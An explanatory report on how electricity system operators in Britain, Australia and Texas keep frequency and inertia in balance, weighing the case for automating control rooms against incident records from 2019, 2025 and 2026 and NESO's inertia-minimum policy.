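# Faster grids and the automation of electricity control rooms

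## How an electricity system is kept in balance

A system operator keeps the supply of electricity equal to demand across a country or region, and keeps the transmission network (the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances) within its limits. The operator is the National Energy System Operator (NESO) in Britain, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) in eastern and southern Australia, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) in most of Texas. Each runs a control room that people staff day and night. Until recently, most of the power they managed came from large stations with heavy spinning generators. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries now supply a growing share, and system operators in Britain, Ireland, Australia and Texas argue that this change calls for more automation in the control room. The strength of that argument depends on which control-room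 jobs people still do and which were automated long ago.

### Frequency and inertia

Wires store almost no energy, so electricity has to enter the network at the same moment customers draw it out. A power station cannot change its fuel supply the moment somebody boils a kettle, so the extra energy first comes from the rotation of the generators, which slow down slightly. When demand drops, they speed up. The generators produce alternating current, which reverses direction in step with their rotors, at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Britain and Australia and 60 in North America. A change in rotor speed therefore changes the frequency across the whole network. Frequency falls when supply is short of demand and rises when there is a surplus. NESO has to keep Britain's frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and, according to its *What is frequency?*, aims to stay within 0.2 Hz in normal conditions.

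Frequency is a single number for an entire system. Operators can use it to detect a shortage of power within moments, but they need other measurements to detect an overloaded line in one part of the country.

Inertia is the energy stored in the rotating machines, which slows changes in frequency. Engineers measure it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s), and one GVA.s is roughly the energy one gigawatt delivers in a second. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives the example of a system with 30 identical generators, each producing 1,000 megawatts (MW). When one fails, customers still draw 30,000 MW, but the other 29 machines receive only enough steam to produce 29,000 MW, so each gives up about 34 MW from its own rotation. A machine of that size stores about 4 GVA.s, enough to run an average American household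 for more than a month. In the first second it loses a little under 1 per cent of that energy, which lowers the frequency from 60 Hz to about 59.7 Hz.

The inertial response is automatic because the generators' rotors are magnetically coupled to the network. A 1,000 MW generator contributes the same inertia whether it is producing 600 MW or its full output, so an operator who is short of inertia needs more machines spinning rather than more output from those already running.

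A synchronous machine has a rotor that turns in step with grid frequency. The generators in coal, gas and nuclear stations are synchronous machines, and so are synchronous condensers, which spin without generating power. NESO's *Operability Strategy Report* (2026) lists synchronous condensers among the replacements for the inertia of gas plant. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries are inverter-based resources. They connect through power electronics, in which an inverter builds alternating current by rapidly switching semiconductors on and off. A solar panel has no moving parts to store energy in. A modern wind turbine does, but the electronics separate its rotation from grid frequency, so a fall in frequency draws no energy out of the blades unless the controls are programmed to release it.

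Most inverters today are grid-following. They track the voltage waveform that synchronous machines create, feed in power to match it, and cannot operate without it. A grid-forming inverter sets its own waveform. Denholm and colleagues point to small isolated networks, typically under 10 MW, that already use grid-forming inverters to run without any synchronous machines. On a large network, a grid-forming inverter can supply some of the support that synchronous machines give. Britain connected its first grid-forming battery in 2025.

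With fewer synchronous machines running, frequency falls faster after a failure, but inverters can correct the fall faster than steam valves. Solar farms holding back some output can move through their full range in less than a second, and wind farms can add as much as a quarter of their capacity per second. Denholm and colleagues conclude that inverter-based resources reduce both the inertia available and the amount the system needs.

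### The layers of control

After a large generator fails, corrections of different speeds follow one another, with a good deal of overlap.

| Layer | When it acts | What or who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Instantly, for a few seconds | Nobody: the physics of the rotors |
| Frequency response | Under a second to tens of seconds | A device at the generator, battery or load |
| Automatic generation control, where it exists | Signals every few seconds, effect over minutes | Central software |
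| Reserve and dispatch | Usually minutes, sometimes less | A person in Britain; elsewhere a person, software or both |
| Scheduling | Hours ahead | People, with forecasting and planning software |

Frequency response is power that changes automatically when a device measures a frequency deviation. In a conventional station the device is a governor, which opens a valve when the shaft slows to let more steam or water into the turbine. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives 5 per cent as a typical "droop" setting. At that setting, a frequency error of 3 Hz would change a generator's output by its full capacity, so an error of 0.1 Hz changes the output of a 1,000 MW generator by about 33 MW, if it has that much to spare. A battery can respond in a similar way without waiting for a valve,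 and one British service acts within half a second. These devices measure the frequency locally and need no message from the control room.

Frequency response stops the fall in frequency but does not bring it back to normal. If the response is too weak, relays, which also act automatically, disconnect blocks of customers, starting when frequency falls to 59.5 Hz in most of the United States.

North American operators also use automatic generation control, central software that typically collects readings of frequency, generator output and flows to neighbouring systems every two to six seconds. It calculates how far the operator's area is out of balance and signals participating generators to raise or lower output or to move to a new megawatt target. This returns frequency to its normal value over several minutes. NESO describes no equivalent step for Britain, where response activates automatically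 and a control room operator dispatches reserve manually (*An Introduction to Electricity System Operability*, 2026).

Reserve is spare capacity that waits for an instruction from a person or from software, though it can still act quickly. In EDF Energy's second-by-second account of a large loss in Britain, a block of response triggered automatically when frequency fell below 49.7 Hz starts delivering 30 seconds after the failure. By 50 seconds, batteries acting on instructions are supplying 400 MW and frequency has risen to 49.86 Hz. The control room then starts replacing the fast services. In Texas, the December 2025 manual for shift supervisors (ERCOT, 2025) sets out when to use one slower kind of reserve. When a displayed measure of quickly available capacity drops below 3,200 MW and looks unlikely to recover within 30 minutes, the supervisor checks that a colleague has deployed the reserve.

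Dispatch means telling units how much power to produce or consume, and much of it is unrelated to sudden failures. British generators choose their own output in the wholesale market until gate closure, an hour before delivery, when their plans become final. NESO then adjusts those plans through the Balancing Mechanism. Units submit offers (prices for producing more or consuming less) and bids (prices for producing less or consuming more), and NESO accepts the ones it needs.

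The National Energy System Operator (NESO) may need generators to change their output because Great Britain as a whole has too little or too much power, or because the power is in the wrong place. A constraint is a limit on power flow or operation set by equipment ratings, voltage or stability. For instance, a line overheats if it carries too much current. In the financial year 2024/25, most of the bids to reduce output that NESO accepted to relieve overloaded routes were in the north of Scotland. These were largely to make wind farms produce less than they could, which is called curtailment. Most of the matching offers to increase output came from generators further south, largely gas power stations. Changing units' planned output in this way to relieve a network limit is called redispatch.

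In Australia, software does more of the balancing. The Australian Energy Market Operator's (AEMO) market system takes participants' bids and runs an optimiser that sets their megawatt levels, according to *Control Room of the Future* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026), a study by Monash University with AEMO.

### A shift in the control room

NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes how the British control room schedules electricity in advance. Forecasters begin to estimate demand weeks ahead and refine the figure until a day before. A strategy team then plans the period from 24 hours to four hours ahead, checking which circuits and generators will be available. An energy team takes over for the last four hours and carries out the dispatch.

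AEMO's *A day in the life of...a Power System Operations Controller* describes the 12-hour shift of An Le, an Australian controller, which begins and ends with a handover. In between, the controller handles dispatch, voltage and security, manages equipment outages, responds to incidents, and works out which of the next day's planned outages are likely to go ahead. Much of this work involves talking to network companies and generators.

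Spoken communication is so central in Texas that ERCOT prescribes its form. The operator gives an instruction, the recipient repeats it back, and the operator confirms it. Operators work at specialised desks under a shift supervisor, but they have a great deal of discretion. The steps in their manual are numbered only for reference, and operators choose the order and may skip some. In an emergency, the operator on duty may cut off customers without asking anyone more senior.

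Goodwin and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record where AEMO operators looked during training exercises. Each workstation has seven screens, which operators fill with many separate programs that come from different vendors and have little connection to each other. One operator took two and a half minutes to investigate an alarm, moving from the alarm list to a network diagram, then to the market system, then to the live measurements. The researchers argue that piecing information together by eye adds to the mental load and impairs decisions when time is short. Their close analysis of that exercise covers only two people, so it is more useful as an illustration of the work than as a measurement. It also suggests that part of the strain comes from poorly matched software, which better displays could relieve without giving machines more authority.

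### Advisory tools and closed-loop authority

An advisory tool is software that recommends an action, which a person must approve before it takes effect. One example is the hourly commitment study in Texas, which identifies hours with too little generating capacity and extra units to bring online. An operator approves the result. If the supervisor expects a shortage that the study missed, the supervisor and the commitment desk operator check whether the software used a reasonable forecast, and correct the forecast if it didn't.

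Closed-loop authority is permission for software or a device to act on the grid without a person approving each action. Automatic generation control has this authority. An older North American rule in *Standard BAL-005-0b* from WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, required operators to run the software continuously unless that harmed reliability, and to adjust generation by hand if it stopped working. The rule has since been replaced.

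A closed-loop system acts on the grid without waiting for approval, while a recommendation has no effect until someone approves it. People still control closed-loop action, but they do so beforehand, when they choose the droop setting, decide which generators take part and limit what the software may send. The distinction has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. An elaborate optimiser may lack the closed-loop authority that the spinning-ball governor of an early power station had.

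### Speed, number and complexity

Arguments for automating control rooms often run together three pressures that call for different remedies.

Speed is a problem when a person cannot respond in time to prevent the damage. This is true in the first seconds after a failure, which automatic devices already handle without human help. Falling inertia is a reason to want faster devices and more careful preparation, but it does not by itself justify letting software choose which power stations will run in half an hour.

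A large number of decisions can overwhelm a control room even when each one is easy and there is time to make it. If ten 50 MW batteries replace one 500 MW gas power station, the operator may have to send ten instructions instead of one. Software that sends a batch of instructions at a single command might be enough to solve this, and the operator would still choose what goes into the batch.

Complexity means that one decision depends on more things than a person can weigh in the time available. NESO reports that difficult conditions increasingly cause several problems at once, and that fixing one can often make another worse. A gas power station that runs to replace curtailed wind may also be providing reserve or supporting voltage, and a cheaper unit could supply the same energy without providing those services.

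NESO's case for changing the control room is mainly that operators have more to manage and the work is becoming more complex. It describes more constraints, more parties to coordinate, and a growing volume of data from sources that weren't designed to work together, and it expects the difficulty to become increasingly significant from 2027. It also mentions time pressure, but it means the pressure of a busy shift rather than the seconds in which frequency falls. It proposes better data and computational tools to support operators' decisions, which is well short of giving software closed-loop authority. NESO gives no figures for decision times or errors in making this case, so for now the claim rests on its own judgement of its workload.

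## How fast disturbances unfold and how fast operators can act

Speed is the easiest of the three pressures to quantify. The size of a loss and the energy stored in rotating machines determine how quickly frequency starts to fall, and that rate gives the number of seconds before customers lose supply.

### The rate of change of frequency

The energy in a spinning rotor is E = ½Jω², where ω is its speed of rotation and J depends on its mass and on how far that mass lies from the axis. When supply falls short of demand by an amount ΔP, the rotors make up the difference, so their stored energy drains away at the rate ΔP. Differentiating the energy gives ΔP = Jω × dω/dt, and Jω is the same as 2E/ω. Frequency is proportional to the speed of rotation, so at the moment of the loss:

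rate of change of frequency = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the frequency just before the loss. The 2 comes from the square in the energy formula, so a rotor that slows by 1 per cent loses about 2 per cent of its energy. In the earlier American example, after one of 30 generators fails, the other 29 store about 116 GVA.s between them. Losing 1 gigawatt (GW) at 60 Hz then gives 60 × 1 / (2 × 116), or 0.26 Hz per second, which matches the drop to about 59.7 Hz in the first second.

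The table applies the formula to a 50 Hz system that has no frequency response and loses 1,800 MW, about the largest single failure British planners allow for.

| Stored energy | Initial fall | Time to 49.2 Hz | Time to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GVA.s | 0.15 Hz per second | 5.3 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| 120 GVA.s | 0.375 Hz per second | 2.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 102 GVA.s | 0.44 Hz per second | 1.8 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

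British standards require frequency to stay above 49.2 Hz after a single failure of this kind, and customers can start to lose supply at 48.8 Hz, according to NESO's director of system operations, Craig Dyke, in *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*. The top row represents a grid with many large power stations running. The other two rows use a recent British minimum for inertia and the lower minimum that NESO has sought.

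These times assume that frequency falls at a constant rate. In practice the fall slows, because motors draw a little less power as frequency drops and because frequency response starts to act. The formula also treats the whole country as one rotor, but frequency close to a fault can change faster than the average in the first moments.

Even in the top row, a person has only 5.3 seconds to act. In one training exercise in the Australian control room, an operator needed two and a half minutes just to investigate an alarm. For frequency to take that long to reach 49.2 Hz after an 1,800 MW loss, the rotors would have to store about 8,400 GVA.s, 28 times the figure in the top row. Manual action was therefore too slow on the old grid as well, which is why engineers gave the job to governors.

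Low inertia mainly reduces the time automatic devices have to respond. A battery that needs half a second to respond uses about a tenth of the available time at 300 GVA.s and more than a quarter at 102 GVA.s. Steam and water valves are affected much more because they take several seconds to deliver their full response.

### How long operators take

Before a manual action takes effect, someone has to notice the problem, work out its cause, choose a remedy and pass on an instruction, and then the equipment has to respond. When operators have prepared the action in advance, all this can take less than a minute, as it did with the batteries in EDF Energy's account of a large loss on the British grid.

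Operators need longer to diagnose a problem and coordinate a response. The best-documented example is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, which UCTE, then the association of continental European grid operators, reconstructed minute by minute. A line in Switzerland failed at 03:01 and overloaded a neighbouring one, which could carry the extra current for about 15 minutes. The Swiss control centre tried to reconnect the first line and telephoned its Italian counterpart at 03:11. By 03:21 Italy had cut its imports by 300 MW, which was not enough. The overloaded line failed at 03:25, and within a few minutes almost all of Italy had lost power.

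North American rules are based on a similar pace. After a sudden loss of generation, NERC gives an operator 15 minutes to bring its area back into balance.

This evidence is thin. The Australian figure describes one alarm in an exercise. The incident timelines give only total elapsed time, so they don't show whether the delay came from noticing the problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do or reaching somebody by telephone. Inquiries also tend to study the days that went badly, which probably makes operators look slower than they usually are. These weaknesses matter a great deal for problems that develop over five or ten minutes, but not for the first seconds after a failure, when even a generous estimate of human speed is far too slow.

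### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, as it should. The following account of what happened next comes mostly from the technical report that National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, sent to the energy regulator, Ofgem.

Within about a second, the grid lost 737 MW from the Hornsea offshore wind farm and 244 MW from a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station. Hornsea's control system had become unstable when the voltage dipped. Around 150 MW of small generators on local networks also disconnected, because the disturbance wrongly triggered relays that detect when a generator is cut off from the main grid. The loss so far was 1,131 MW.

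More small generators then disconnected because frequency was falling too quickly. Many had relays that tripped if it changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. According to the formula, losing 1,131 MW causes a faster change than that on any system storing less than about 226 GVA.s. These disconnections removed roughly another 350 MW, bringing the total loss to nearly 1,500 MW. Lower inertia had increased the loss as well as speeding up the fall in frequency.

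The operator was holding about 1 GW to cover a sudden loss, the minimum under the security standard, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK battery storage firms eye post-blackout opportunities*. That reserve, and the drop in demand that comes with falling frequency, stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz about 25 seconds after the lightning. Frequency had begun to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing another 210 MW. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz at 76 seconds after the lightning, and relays cut off about 5 per cent of demand. The event affected over one million customers, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026).

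Control room staff instructed more generation, and frequency was back to normal less than five minutes after the lightning. That is a respectable time for people to restore a system, but the recovery came too late to prevent the disconnections. In the half minute between the first recovery and the gas turbine's failure, an operator could have helped only if they had known that steam pressure was building up in one particular power station.

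The decisions that could have changed the outcome came earlier. The operator could have held more response, at a higher daily cost year-round. Owners of small generators could have reset their relays, and a programme to make them do so was already under way. The wind farm's owner, which installed an update to its control software the next day, could have corrected the software sooner.

Automatic devices thus both contained the event and caused much of it. Protection settings on wind farms had also contributed to South Australia's blackout in 2016. A relay or a wind farm controller follows its settings within a fraction of a second, whether or not they suit the state of the grid. On a fast grid nobody can correct it in time, so someone has to find bad settings beforehand.

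Two local network companies began reconnecting customers before the system operator had told them to, which could have lowered frequency again. They later agreed to pay £1.5 million.

Institutions responded by focusing on preparation. National Grid ESO recommended a review of whether the minimum holding was still high enough. The security standard was changed to require an annual report on frequency risk, in which the operator sets out which losses it will cover and at what cost.

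### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was a failure of voltage control, and frequency collapsed only at the end. Voltage varies from place to place and depends on reactive power, the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields without delivering net energy. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises voltage. A reactor, a large coil connected to the network, absorbs reactive power and lowers voltage. Synchronous machines can produce or absorb it, and they adjust continuously. Most Spanish wind and solar farms did not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, because the rules at the time required them to hold a fixed ratio of reactive to real power.

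An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reconstructed the sequence.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:07 | Power and voltage oscillate in Spain and Portugal, about once every 1.6 seconds |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A slower oscillation, about once every five seconds, involves much of the European grid |
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar generators begin to disconnect |
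| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Over 1,600 MW more disconnects across southern and central Spain |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The system has collapsed |

The operators responded to the oscillations within minutes. They reduced exports to France, reconnected lines inside Spain to tie the network together more tightly, and changed the control mode of a direct-current link to France. The oscillations died away, but the voltage rose because lower exports left lines more lightly loaded and the reconnected lines added reactive power. NESO describes this kind of complexity, where dealing with one problem makes another worse, in its own control room.

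Generators started to disconnect because of high voltage. Many of them had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and set off relays that disconnected generators at other sites. Automatic disconnection of customers, the last defence against falling frequency, reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage further.

The collapse came only 27 seconds after the transformer trip. No control room could have diagnosed a spreading overvoltage in that time, and any reactor that an operator still had to switch on would have been useless. In the ten minutes before 12:32, an operator who saw the danger could have switched reactors or lines, but voltages on the main network were still within the permitted range and gave no clear warning.

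The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, looked for another gas power station in the south to help control voltage, but the Spanish government's inquiry found that none could start before about 14:00. The inquiry also traced part of the problem to the evening before, when one of ten synchronous power stations scheduled for voltage control became unavailable and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. Red Eléctrica and the generating companies still disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica says power stations did not absorb the reactive power they were obliged to, and the companies say it scheduled too few stations.

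Speed is a stronger argument for automation here than it was in 2019, because automatic voltage control at wind and solar farms could have acted in seconds where people needed minutes. This supports using a device at each site that can act on local measurements. It supports central software that chooses countermeasures less, because that software would have had to account for how damping the oscillations would affect voltage, which the operators' own procedures did not do.

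NESO judged that Britain was well protected against a similar sequence of events but had to keep improving its voltage management, according to the trade publication Enlit. The UK government's *NESO's North Hyde report* also describes the British system as highly resilient to the factors involved. Ofgem still asked the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) to study how exposed Britain might become to the same kind of failure, and the IET began that study in August 2025.

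### Britain, 23 June 2026

British operators had hours, rather than seconds, to deal with the low frequency of 23 June 2026. Lorenzo Young (2026) reports in *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* that temperatures reached a record 37.7°C that month and wholesale prices rose above £500 per megawatt-hour on the day. Wind was low, demand was high and fewer gas power stations than usual were available. Flows on the interconnectors, the cables that link Britain to neighbouring countries, also made the operators' job harder.

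Watt-Logic, a blog strongly critical of NESO, reconstructed the day's events from public data. Demand ran above the day-ahead forecast from 8 a.m., and by late afternoon the gap was over 1,500 MW. NESO updates its forecast during the day without publishing the changes, so the control room may have expected the shortfall. Between 18:30 and 20:30, frequency dropped below 49.8 Hz several times. NESO had already traded up to its 1,500 MW limit on the interconnectors. It then used an emergency instruction to reduce exports to the Netherlands and obtained emergency assistance from France, after which frequency steadied.

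The lowest frequency of the week was 49.66 Hz. Watt-Logic calls 49.8 Hz the safe operating limit, but Dyke describes it as an internal guideline for routine conditions and points out that the statutory limit is 49.5 Hz. No customer lost supply. NESO had not issued a margin notice, its formal request for more generating capacity, for that evening. It issued one for the next day, the first ever in summer, and another for 26 June.

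A long period of low frequency is dangerous mainly because something else might fail before frequency recovers. Without any response, an 1,800 MW loss on a system storing 300 GVA.s would take frequency from 49.66 Hz to 49.2 Hz in 3.1 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds from 50 Hz. Less response would also be available, because devices that react to low frequency would already be delivering part of their power and batteries would be running down.

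Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026) quotes press reports in which a control room engineer complained, "We had not 1 MW left to instruct." The engineer also said that response was depleted and that one fault would have caused a full blackout. That last claim goes further than the published evidence, because automatic disconnection of some customers would have come first and might have prevented a full blackout.

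NESO's public account and its internal papers gave different impressions. Dyke wrote that frequency and voltage stayed within limits and that no lines or cables were overloaded. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, told Parliament that the operator had covered the largest loss throughout. *Energy minister accused of misleading MPs over grid safety limits* (Jones, 2026) reports that internal documents emerged two days later listing five constraint breaches with "no available pre or post-action mitigation options". The Times put the largest at 700 MW. According to one of the documents, "system security was compromised". NESO confirmed that the documents were genuine but called their findings preliminary.

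Both accounts of the lines could be true. A constraint usually keeps the flow low enough for the network to survive the next fault, so operators can exceed it for hours without overloading anything if nothing fails. Even if no lines were overloaded, the grid may not have been secure.

Operators may sometimes let more power through a route if they have an action ready to take after a fault. This is safe only if they can complete it before the remaining equipment overheats. Ofgem's *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system*, the terms of reference for its inquiry, refers to post-fault actions that NESO identified in a later review. Ofgem wants to know whether staff could realistically have taken them, given the pressure and what they knew at the time. NESO appears to have later found options that its first reports said did not exist. If staff could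 have used them only with hindsight, the case for better advisory tools is stronger.

Slow reactions do not explain how the evening became so tight, because faster dispatch would have added nothing once every available unit had its instructions. With several hours' warning, operators could have sought more capacity, started slower power stations or cut exports earlier. Watt-Logic also asks why NESO did not lower voltage slightly, which reduces demand without disconnecting anyone.

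Better forecasts might have helped. Watt-Logic puts the average day-ahead forecast error at about 800 MW in the first half of 2026, up from around 600 MW in the early 2020s, and suggests that small solar installations, batteries and electric cars are making demand harder to predict. It also cites a Times report on a study by the consultancy Cornwall Insight, which found that NESO could not accurately model the modern power system. On 17 June, NESO began buying an extra 200 to 400 MW of automatic response because unexpected changes in power were pushing frequency out of its usual range. It was still looking for the cause of those changes.

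NESO's *Conditions during July Hot Weather* (2026), a letter to Ofgem, sets out whistleblowers' allegations that Corporate Affairs staff had discouraged stabilising actions in order to protect NESO's reputation. The whistleblowers also alleged that senior managers had told operators to keep "live documents" without a version history, so that no record of key decisions would survive. NESO's chief executive, Fintan Slye, told staff that the allegations were false.

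Two inquiries followed. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland interviewed 36 witnesses about the allegations of interference and the handling of records, and reported on 19 October. It found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records, or that Corporate Affairs had directly interfered with control room decisions. Its remit did not cover whether the grid had met security standards (EconoTimes, *Britain's Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records*, 2026).

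The firm did find "cultural, governance and control issues", a disconnect between the control room and NESO's leadership, and high stress among engineers about their ability to ensure adequate supply. Slye resigned on 3 December after NESO's board concluded that the organisation needed new leadership, according to Jamie Young (2026), in *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership*.

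Ofgem commissioned the other inquiry, into the operation of the grid, on 17 July. NESO is carrying it out, which Watt-Logic considers unacceptable because NESO is accused of concealing what happened. Ofgem has tried to limit the conflict of interest by separating the review team from NESO's executives, ordering the preservation of records and reserving the right to interview control room staff anonymously. The team must submit its final report by 11 December 2026, and Ofgem aims to publish its conclusions by 31 January 2027. Until then, it remains unclear whether the British grid was secure on the evening of 23 June.

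## Measuring inertia and setting a minimum

The time available after a failure depends on how much energy the rotors store. No single meter measures this for a whole country, so operators have to estimate it. They also set a minimum for stored energy, and pay to stay above it when too few machines are running. People choose the minimum months in advance, which means deciding how fast frequency may fall and how much to rely on automatic devices to stop the fall.

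### Estimating inertia

The easiest method is to add up the energy stored in the large machines that are running. Their power output doesn't affect the total, so the operator needs only a list of connected machines and the energy each one stores. The total leaves out small generators on local networks, and the motors in factories and buildings that also turn in step with the grid. NESO calls their contribution demand inertia and does not monitor it directly.

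To put a number on demand inertia, NESO works backwards from past failures. Rearranging the formula for the rate of change of frequency gives:

stored energy = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × rate of change of frequency)

Suppose a 1,000 MW power station fails and frequency starts to fall at 0.125 Hz per second. The system must have been storing 200 GVA.s. If the known machines account for 160 GVA.s, the other 40 came from demand. NESO repeats this calculation for a set of past events and relates the results to the level of demand at the time. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) explains that NESO then uses a low value, which 95 per cent of the events exceeded. A low estimate is safer because an operator who overestimates inertia will hold too little response.

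Small errors about the event cause large errors in the estimate of demand inertia. If 100 MW of small generators also disconnected in this example and nobody noticed, the true loss was 1,100 MW and the system was storing 220 GVA.s. The estimated total is then too low by about a tenth, but demand inertia is estimated at 40 GVA.s when it is really 60. A battery that responds very quickly can make the estimate too high, because it slows the fall in frequency as extra inertia would.

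Ofgem commissioned Keith Bell, a professor at the University of Strathclyde, to review NESO's approach independently. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, Bell (2026) doubted that a single factor for demand inertia could be right in all conditions, because the mix of equipment changes with the hour, season and weather. NESO doesn't measure total demand directly either. As Bell understands it, NESO takes the metered output of generators on the transmission network and subtracts estimated losses. Strong output from small wind farms therefore looks the same as low demand. Bell wants reliable power readings at every point where the transmission network feeds a local one.

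Two other methods don't require a failure. Frequency always varies slightly, so an operator with fast, synchronised sensors can compare the small natural changes in a region's power flows with the changes in its frequency. Alternatively, a device can inject a pulse of known size and the sensors can measure the resulting change in frequency. On a system storing 120 GVA.s, a 10 MW pulse changes frequency at only about 0.002 Hz per second, so the device has to repeat the pulse many times for the effect to stand out from the background.

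| Method | Inputs | When it gives a new value | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up machines | Which machines are connected, and the energy each stores | When a machine starts or stops | Demand inertia |
| Past failures | Size of the loss and initial fall in frequency | After a large failure | Unseen losses, fast response |
| Natural fluctuations | Regional power flows and frequency | Continuously, after averaging | Weak signals, automatic controls |
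| Injected pulses | A known pulse and the measured reply | Continuously, after averaging | Background noise |

NESO accepts that working from a limited number of failures involves some error, but it does not give a percentage. Bell understands that Scotland has had a number of suitable sensors for ten years or more, while England and Wales have very few. NESO also has access to data from about 40 devices across Britain that belong to Reactive Technologies, which sells the pulse method.

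A critic on the industry news site KeyFacts Energy argues that NESO regularly lets inertia fall below its own minimum, and that it measures inertia in real time only in Scotland. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) says that inertia stayed above the minimum throughout 2024. NESO's figures are estimates even after the event, so there are no meter readings that could settle the dispute.

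### The relays behind the British minimum

A fault can cut a small generator off from the main grid together with some nearby customers. If the generator keeps running, it can endanger repair crews who expect the lines to be dead. Loss-of-mains relays, which added to the loss of generation on 9 August 2019, are meant to prevent this by disconnecting the generator. Many were set to trip when the grid's frequency changed by 0.125 Hz per second. That setting suited a grid with plenty of inertia, but a grid storing 140 GVA.s reaches that rate when it loses just 700 MW.

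The Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme paid owners to replace or reset their relays, and most of those that measure the rate of change of frequency now trip at 1 Hz per second. NESO still allows for 126 MW of generators set to trip at 0.125 Hz per second, 67 MW at 0.2 and 190 MW at 0.5, including margins for sites it is unsure about. Another 1,717 MW has vector shift relays, which react to a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage waveform. Such jumps are local, and NESO puts the typical largest loss from them in any one region at about 131 MW.

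In June 2023, Ofgem approved cutting the minimum inertia from 140 to 120 GVA.s. NESO delayed the cut after unexpected oscillations on the grid that summer, then lowered the minimum to 130 GVA.s on 28 February 2024 and to 120 GVA.s on 19 June. By January 2025, it estimated that the change had saved over £200 million.

The proposed minimum of 102 GVA.s is meant to keep frequency from falling faster than 0.5 Hz per second after a loss of 1,800 MW. NESO expects the largest single failure to reach that size when the Hinkley Point C nuclear station connects. Staying within that limit takes 50 × 1.8 / (2 × 0.5), or 90 GVA.s, of inertia. NESO adds 12 GVA.s because the failed unit's own inertia is also lost.

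This calculation ignores the relays that still have old settings. If all the generators with settings of 0.2 Hz per second or below were running and tripped at once, the loss would be 1,993 MW and frequency would change at 0.55 Hz per second, enough to trip the next group. In practice, relays take time to act, and fast response would already be arriving. NESO includes these extra losses in its simulations. It also calculates that it would take a loss of 3.3 GW to reach 1 Hz per second, the rate at which it expects most small generators to disconnect and cause a national blackout.

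### Weighing likelihood against cost

NESO's annual Frequency Risk and Control Report, introduced after the 2019 event, covers three kinds of failure. The simplest is the loss of a single large generator or interconnector. NESO estimates how often this happens from three years of breakdowns, grouping generators by fuel type. For faults on the transmission network that also trip vector shift relays, it uses historical fault rates. Simultaneous failures of several units are too rare and varied to model in detail, so NESO fits a statistical estimate to the few on record.

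For each of several frequency limits, NESO calculates the largest loss the grid could survive under a given policy without frequency passing that limit. It compares this figure with the possible losses in every half-hour of the year. Any larger loss adds to the remaining risk according to its likelihood. The results below assume that NESO buys enough Dynamic Containment, a fast automatic response service, to cover every single-unit loss.

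| Minimum inertia | Frequency below 49.2 Hz | Frequency below 48.8 Hz | Yearly cost of inertia and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA.s | Once in 7.40 years | Once in 26.09 years | £524 million |
| 120 GVA.s | Once in 7.28 years | Once in 25.89 years | £266 million |
| 110 GVA.s | Once in 7.25 years | Once in 25.83 years | £198 million |
| 102 GVA.s | Once in 7.24 years | Once in 25.83 years | £170 million |

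The risk hardly changes because NESO makes up for the missing inertia with response, at an extra cost of about £22,000 a year. Most of the losses that remain uncovered are so large that they would break the limits at any of these levels. The table is therefore good evidence that fast response can replace inertia cheaply if it works as specified. The table doesn't test whether the response will work, because the model assumes it does.

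The estimated risk depends far more on how often things are assumed to fail than on the level of inertia. After reviewing events from 2019 to 2024, NESO raised the likelihood of a large simultaneous failure from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. That change alone raised the estimated risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 27 years to once in about 7. NESO points out that the grid had not become less secure. But since revising one input can change the result almost fourfold, the model doesn't justify quoting risk to two decimal places.

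NESO also proposed holding 200 MW of Dynamic Containment beyond what single-unit losses require, up from 100 MW. It estimated that the full 200 MW would cost £3.2 million a year and reduce the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz to once in 23 years. Covering every simultaneous failure would cost about £20 million a year and sometimes need 3 GW of the service, far more than the market could supply.

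One of NESO's tests does show a need for operators to act. On 14 March 2025, three generating units failed almost together, with a combined loss of about 1.8 GW, when the grid had 276 GVA.s of inertia. NESO simulated the same loss with far less inertia and a starting frequency of 49.85 Hz. Frequency stayed above 49.2 Hz but struggled to return to 49.5 Hz within the required 60 seconds, and NESO concluded that the control room would have to instruct reserve. The loss was bigger than NESO's policy covers, but an operator would have less than a minute to choose and send those instructions. That is a better argument for automating reserve than anything in the first two seconds of the fall.

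### Objections and Ofgem's two decisions

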